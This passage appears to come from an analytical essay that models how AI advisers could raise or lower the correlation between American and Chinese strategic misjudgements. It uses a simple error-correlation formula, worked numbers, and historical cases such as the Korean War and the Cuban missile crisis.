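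Two militaries can study the same war without making the same mistake. After the Gulf War, China looked for ways to offset American power, such as mine warfare, instead of simply copying it. Officers who learn a rival's doctrine may also predict that rival better and so make fewer errors. On this evidence, the Chinese and American militaries share a good deal of professional knowledge but much less political education, and it is uncertain how closely their errors correlate.

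### How much an AI adviser adds

Suppose each government averages its officials' estimate and its AI adviser's, giving them equal weight, and that all the errors have a variance of 1. The result depends on four correlations. Two are familiar: between the two sides' human errors, and between the two advisers' errors. Domestic overlap is the correlation between an adviser's errors and those of the officials it serves. Cross-border overlap is the correlation between an adviser's errors and those of the rival's officials. Then

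error correlation = (human correlation + AI correlation + 2 × cross-border overlap) ÷ (2 + 2 × domestic overlap)

The top line adds up every pairing of a Washington error with a Beijing error. The bottom line is needed because a government's combined error varies more when its officials and its adviser make the same mistakes.

Suppose the errors of two governments' officials correlate at 0.5 and those of their AI advisers at 0.6. If human and AI errors are unrelated, the governments' combined errors correlate at 1.1 ÷ 2, or 0.55, so AI adds 0.05. If human and AI errors instead have a domestic overlap of 0.4 and a cross-border overlap of 0.3, the correlation is 1.7 ÷ 2.8, or 0.61, and AI adds 0.11. If each adviser exactly duplicates its own officials' errors, the correlation stays at 0.5.

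The repetition argument works only if the repetition is nearly complete or stays mostly within each country. Partial overlap more than doubles the increase in correlation in this example, because each adviser makes some of the rival officials' mistakes as well as its own side's. If cross-border overlap were only 0.1, the correlation would be 0.46, lower than without AI. A ministry that trains its adviser on its own officers' ratings may get cross-border overlap about that low. An adviser that relies on the world's public writing about strategy will probably overlap more with both sides.

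Nobody seems to have measured the human correlation for American and Chinese officials, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table keeps the AI correlation at 0.6.

| Human correlation | Added by AI, no overlap | Added by AI, overlaps of 0.4 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | −0.10 | −0.09 |

In the bottom row, AI advice makes the governments' errors less alike because the AI advisers have less in common than the officials do. If officials in both capitals share most of their mistakes, the sceptic's case is stronger than the sceptic claims. But if their educations lead them to make different mistakes, the sceptic's premise is wrong, and AI advice could add more correlation.

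The advisers' errors may also overlap more with one government's officials than with the other's. Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese models' values lean American. Suppose that lean extends to strategy, so that both advisers' errors correlate at 0.4 with those of American officials and 0.2 with those of Chinese officials. If American and Chinese officials' errors still correlate at 0.5, the governments' errors correlate at 0.66. Beijing's adviser would then repeat human errors, as the sceptic expects, but mostly those of American officials.

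Soviet experts took up American arms-control theory over years of meetings, and they knew it was American. But a Chinese officer who reads an AI's fluent answer in Mandarin might not realise that its reasoning came from American books.

Averaging human and AI estimates can make large shared mistakes rarer even as it raises the correlation between the governments' errors. If the two sources are equally accurate, averaging reduces each government's error variance from 1 to 0.5 when the sources' errors are unrelated, and to 0.7 with overlaps of 0.4 and 0.3. If errors follow a bell curve, both governments would overestimate by more than one standard deviation on about 6.3 per cent of questions without AI. With AI, both would overestimate by at least that much on 2.6 per cent of questions without overlap and 4.8 per cent with it.

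### One model and many analysts

That improvement depends on treating each government's human judgement as if it came from one person. In practice, many analysts contribute and some of their individual mistakes cancel out, but a model's mistake doesn't cancel out if every analyst consults that model.

Suppose a government averages the views of a very large number of analysts, and any two analysts' errors correlate at 0.3. Each analyst's error has a variance of 1, but the average has a variance of only 0.3. Now every analyst combines their own view equally with the same answer from a model that is as accurate as one analyst and makes unrelated errors. Each analyst improves, because the variance of their error falls to 0.5. The government as a whole gets slightly worse:

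(0.3 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.325

Using the model is sensible for each analyst, yet the group would have done better to treat it as one more colleague. To compare two such governments, suppose that an American analyst's errors correlate with a Chinese analyst's at 0.15. Without AI, the two governments' errors then correlate at 0.15 ÷ 0.3, or 0.5, as before. If the two models' errors correlate at 0.6, AI raises this to 0.58:

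(0.15 + 0.6) ÷ (0.3 + 1) ≈ 0.58

This time large shared mistakes also become more common. Both governments overestimate by more than one of their original standard deviations on 7.6 per cent of questions, up from 6.3 per cent.

The spread of opinion among the analysts also halves, because half of each analyst's estimate now comes from the same answer. A president who saw twenty analysts in close agreement might think the estimate was reliable, even though it had become slightly less accurate.

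How realistic this is depends on how governments use the models. An agency could avoid much of the problem by having analysts write down their own estimates before consulting the model. The American official who makes his staff run every product through AI could be making the problem worse, though the staff may use it only to tidy the prose. Adding more models would help only a little, because their errors are correlated too.

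Disagreement within a government can matter a great deal in a crisis. In October 1962 several of President Kennedy's advisers at first wanted to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and he chose a naval blockade after days of argument. Soviet officers also disagreed about nuclear war. Nye cites a general who wrote in 1965 that it was a dangerous illusion to think nuclear war could still serve politics, and a lieutenant colonel who warned that giving up on victory would sap morale. Johnston's work on competing strategic cultures suggests that Chinese officials differ among themselves too. A single model would weaken such arguments if it gave each side the same first draft, even if no one was silenced.

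Officials can also overrule the model, which removes errors when they know something it doesn't. But if they keep only the advice that agrees with what they already believe, their judgements hardly change and AI adds little correlation, much as the sceptic expects, although they may become more confident in their old mistakes.

One government may pay more attention to its adviser than the other does. If Washington gives its adviser half the weight and Beijing's leaders ignore theirs, the correlation between the governments' errors in the original example, with no overlap, falls from 0.5 to 0.35. AI would then make those errors less alike even though the advisers were highly correlated.

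### Will the rival back down if pressed?

The two governments have misjudged this question before. In October 1950, during the Korean War, China warned through India's ambassador that it would intervene if American troops crossed into North Korea. American leaders largely dismissed the warning as a bluff, and China intervened. After his army's early victories, Mao ordered it to push into the South, hoping to drive the Americans out of Korea. They stayed, and by the summer of 1951 the front was close to where the war had begun.

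In the Korean War, China and the United States each expected pressure to work better than it did, though Mao and the American commanders had very little education in common. Christopher Twomey's book *The Military Lens* links failures of deterrence between the two countries to differences in their doctrines. Different doctrines can evidently lead two governments to matching errors. The war therefore supports the sceptic's claim that leaders make such mistakes without AI, but not the explanation that they learned them from the same books.

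Part of the explanation may be that quite different traditions share an optimistic view of what pressure can achieve. The pattern Stevens describes relies on a hard first blow to teach the enemy a lesson. System destruction warfare is based on the assumption that an enemy will lose the "will and ability to resist" once its systems stop working. Much American writing on deterrence is about threats that make a rival give way. Officers in both countries can therefore overestimate how soon the rival will stop, even if none of these traditions borrowed from the others.

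National pride could have the same effect. Mahnken says in *Secrecy and stratagem* that one would expect a state with a highly ethnocentric strategic culture to overestimate its strength relative to its rivals'. If two rival states both do this, each expects the other to yield. Two copies of one model can make the same role-relative error.

For this question, the human correlation may already be fairly high, which favours the sceptic. But even a level shift, which adds no correlation, could decide whether the two governments press each other. In the earlier example, the true chance that the rival backs down was 30 per cent, both AI advisers put it at 70, and pressing made sense only above 50. Suppose officials in both capitals put it at 45 per cent, which is too high but still below the threshold for pressing. If each government averages its officials' estimate with its AI adviser's, it gets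 57.5 per cent and decides to press.

The same averaging could also prevent a clash. If the officials' estimate were 60 per cent and the advisers' correct estimate were 30, the average would be 45 and both governments would hold back. The most important question here is therefore whether models overrate pressure more than officials do. If models overrate a rival's readiness to carry out threats, as Panda and Reddie's argument implies, they may well overrate pressure less.

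Researchers could start with smaller confrontations. For example, they could ask retired American and Chinese officers to predict, before and after seeing an AI adviser's forecast, whether coastguard ships will withdraw from a disputed reef within a month. A few dozen such cases would give rough estimates of all four correlations in the formula and show whether the officers or the models overpredicted withdrawals. The officers would have to agree to take part. Also, a coastguard captain who leaves a reef gives up far less than a government that abandons a blockade.
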